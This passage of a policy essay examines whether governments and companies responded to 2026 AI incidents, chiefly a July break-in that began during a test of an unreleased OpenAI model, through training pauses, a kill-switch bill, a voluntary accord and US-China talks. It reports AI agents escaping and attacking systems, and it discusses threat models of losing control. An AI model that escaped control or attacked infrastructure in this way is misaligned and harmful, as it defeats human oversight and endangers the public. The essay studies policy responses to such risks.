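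The link between incident and decision is unusually strong here, because the companies cited the incidents as their reason and acted within weeks. They may also have feared lawsuits, regulators or losing customers. The August pauses were short, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which Irwin describes as harder to monitor than earlier models. No national leader made these decisions, but they do show that people who run AI programmes will sometimes accept delays after an accident they caused.

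### What Congress and the president did

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would require developers of the largest systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or a shutdown. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

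The sponsors had probably begun drafting the bill before the disclosure, since two days is very little time to write one, and the disclosure then gave them a good moment to publish. The text also fits the incident poorly. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill was still in committee in late November.

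The incidents brought senators of both parties back to earlier proposals. In September Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped to advance a bill on catastrophic risks but was not sure of an agreement. By then the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Later that autumn Representative Lori Trahan began reworking a bill on oversight of advanced AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would require disclosures about AI systems that help to build their successors. Hinton had warned about such systems in September, but the subject was already in the news, and no account of the bill credits his briefing.

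President Trump's main domestic response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for AI), which he and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so how much it constrains the companies depends on what they choose to do. Three days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

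### Talks with China

The United States and China held an AI dialogue in September, just before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. At the end of the visit, the two governments agreed to hold further talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

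The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, so the July break-in did not prompt the dialogue. The Biden administration had also held such talks in Geneva in 2024. The summer's events are more likely to have influenced the incident channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued that such a channel could help if escaped agents reached sensitive American or Chinese systems and one government had to persuade the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had faced the same difficulty.

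Xi's warnings are also hard to attribute to the incidents. On 24 September he urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to China's official news agency, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China's Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words in October 2023. A country that is behind in AI also has a reason to recommend restraint to the country ahead. Xi may believe what he says, but repeating an existing position at a summit requires no concession from him, whereas letting foreign inspectors see a Chinese training run would.

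The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This sounds broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons. No written statement from the talks included the new commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and nobody has said which actions count as major. The US defence secretary had announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September.

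The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but notes that he gave no details. He did not stop talking about the race:

| Date in 2026 | On control | On the race |
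|---|---|---|
| 25 and 26 September | Agrees to a dialogue and an incident channel | Refuses to put on "brakes" |
| 19 November | "We have to be careful" | Opposes anything to "control or stifle" AI |
| 20 November | Announces "joint guardrails" | "Whoever wins SI wins" |

The Trump administration therefore added talk of control to its talk of the race. When an interviewer asked Bessent how the two fitted together, he called them "very different" and repeated that the United States must stay ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In the quotations in the table, Trump treated AI as both a race to win and a technology to watch, but he did not present losing control as a way of losing the race.

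Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Trump's belief in an American lead in the AI race gave him more room to approve the talks. The model by Roussel and colleagues would predict roughly this, since a frontrunner with a large lead has the least to lose from restraint. It also suggests that the talks could become harder to defend if China caught up, even if the danger had grown.

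Trump had several other possible reasons to change his tone in November. The Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't show how many voters feared a loss of control over AI and how many disliked having a data centre near their home. A series of failures had also disrupted air travel, banks and email that month, and the White House had removed its cyber director. Officials blamed the failures on maintenance and technical changes. Some of those changes fixed flaws that AI had found. Trump also wanted to extend a trade truce with China, and the same officials were leading the talks on trade and on AI.

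The follow-up dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No published account confirms that it took place. Bessent had earlier said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be more useful than another general statement, and it would require fairly little of either side, because neither would have to slow down.

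### Which responses were costly

The main steps taken in 2026 required different things of the people who took them, and the July break-in could have contributed more to some than to others.

| Step | What it cost | Was it under way before the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Order on seeing models before release, June | Some work for developers | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Nothing unless it passes | Probably, in draft |
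| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Lost training time and a delayed model | No |
| White House accord, September | Little, because it is voluntary | No sign of it |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Little | The dialogue was, but there is no sign that the channel was |
| "Joint guardrails" and human control of military AI, November | Nothing until somebody writes them down | There was a narrower pledge in 2024 |

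Only OpenAI's pauses both required a substantial sacrifice and clearly resulted from the incidents. Most of the government measures required little sacrifice, were already under way or were unfinished. Leaders may still have taken the danger seriously. Governments take longer than companies to act, and a president worried about loss of control might reasonably want a deal with China before slowing American developers.

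The same government's response that autumn to a threat from China is a better comparison. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a businesswoman close to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Her former company was already suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put her former company and six others on a trade blacklist. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, as Lau and colleagues recount. By contrast, the Kill Switch Act was still in committee four months after the break-in.

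Someone who believes in the discount would expect this difference, but there are good alternative explanations. The government already had export controls, a department to enforce them and a blacklist it could add names to, but no comparable law on runaway AI. The Commerce Department may have been preparing its rule for months. The scandal also did not make Trump uniformly tougher, since he pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back as chief executive after Huang resigned. Having a measure ready may have mattered more than how anyone weighed the two dangers, as with the drafted British emergency law and the existing American vaccine contract. A fairer test would take a year in which Congress had already created the power to halt a training run, and compare how readily officials used it with how readily they restricted chips.

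### Incidents compared with exercises

On 21 July 2026, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress were playing a war game against a simulated China. The game is not known to have led to any decision. Within four months of the disclosure, OpenAI had paused training twice, senators had returned to old proposals, and House members of both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety. The caucus was formed partly to investigate future failures and advise Congress on them, but even it promises to reduce the dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

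The comparison favours real incidents over games, but it is rough. The break-in was news around the world, while the game had a handful of players, so the break-in had many more chances to influence somebody. Because everyone heard about it, there is no group of uninformed leaders to show what would have happened without it. The effects of a famous incident are also more likely to be reported than those of a tabletop exercise.

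Still, there are reasons to expect incidents to be more persuasive. General LeMay could accuse the organisers of the Sigma games of rigging the result, but nobody scripted the Hugging Face attack. It happened to an American company, so officials could not blame China. It also gave evidence of how AI systems behave, whereas a scripted escape mainly shows players what its designers imagined. A leader who becomes more worried after a real break-in is more likely to be getting closer to the true risk than one who becomes more worried after a game, although neither experience establishes how worried the leader should be.

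However, waiting for incidents is a poor way to correct leaders' judgement. An incident mild enough to learn from may not resemble a catastrophic one, and people may prepare for the last failure, as Britain did when it prepared for influenza. Officials also did not learn from the break-ins how to respond to a worse one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

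The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text of the new US-China channel would define an "incident", and who would be at each end of the line. Officials from both countries could find out by rehearsing a call in an exercise. One team would have to explain that an AI system had escaped and was accidentally attacking the other country's power grid, and the other team would have to decide whether to believe it.
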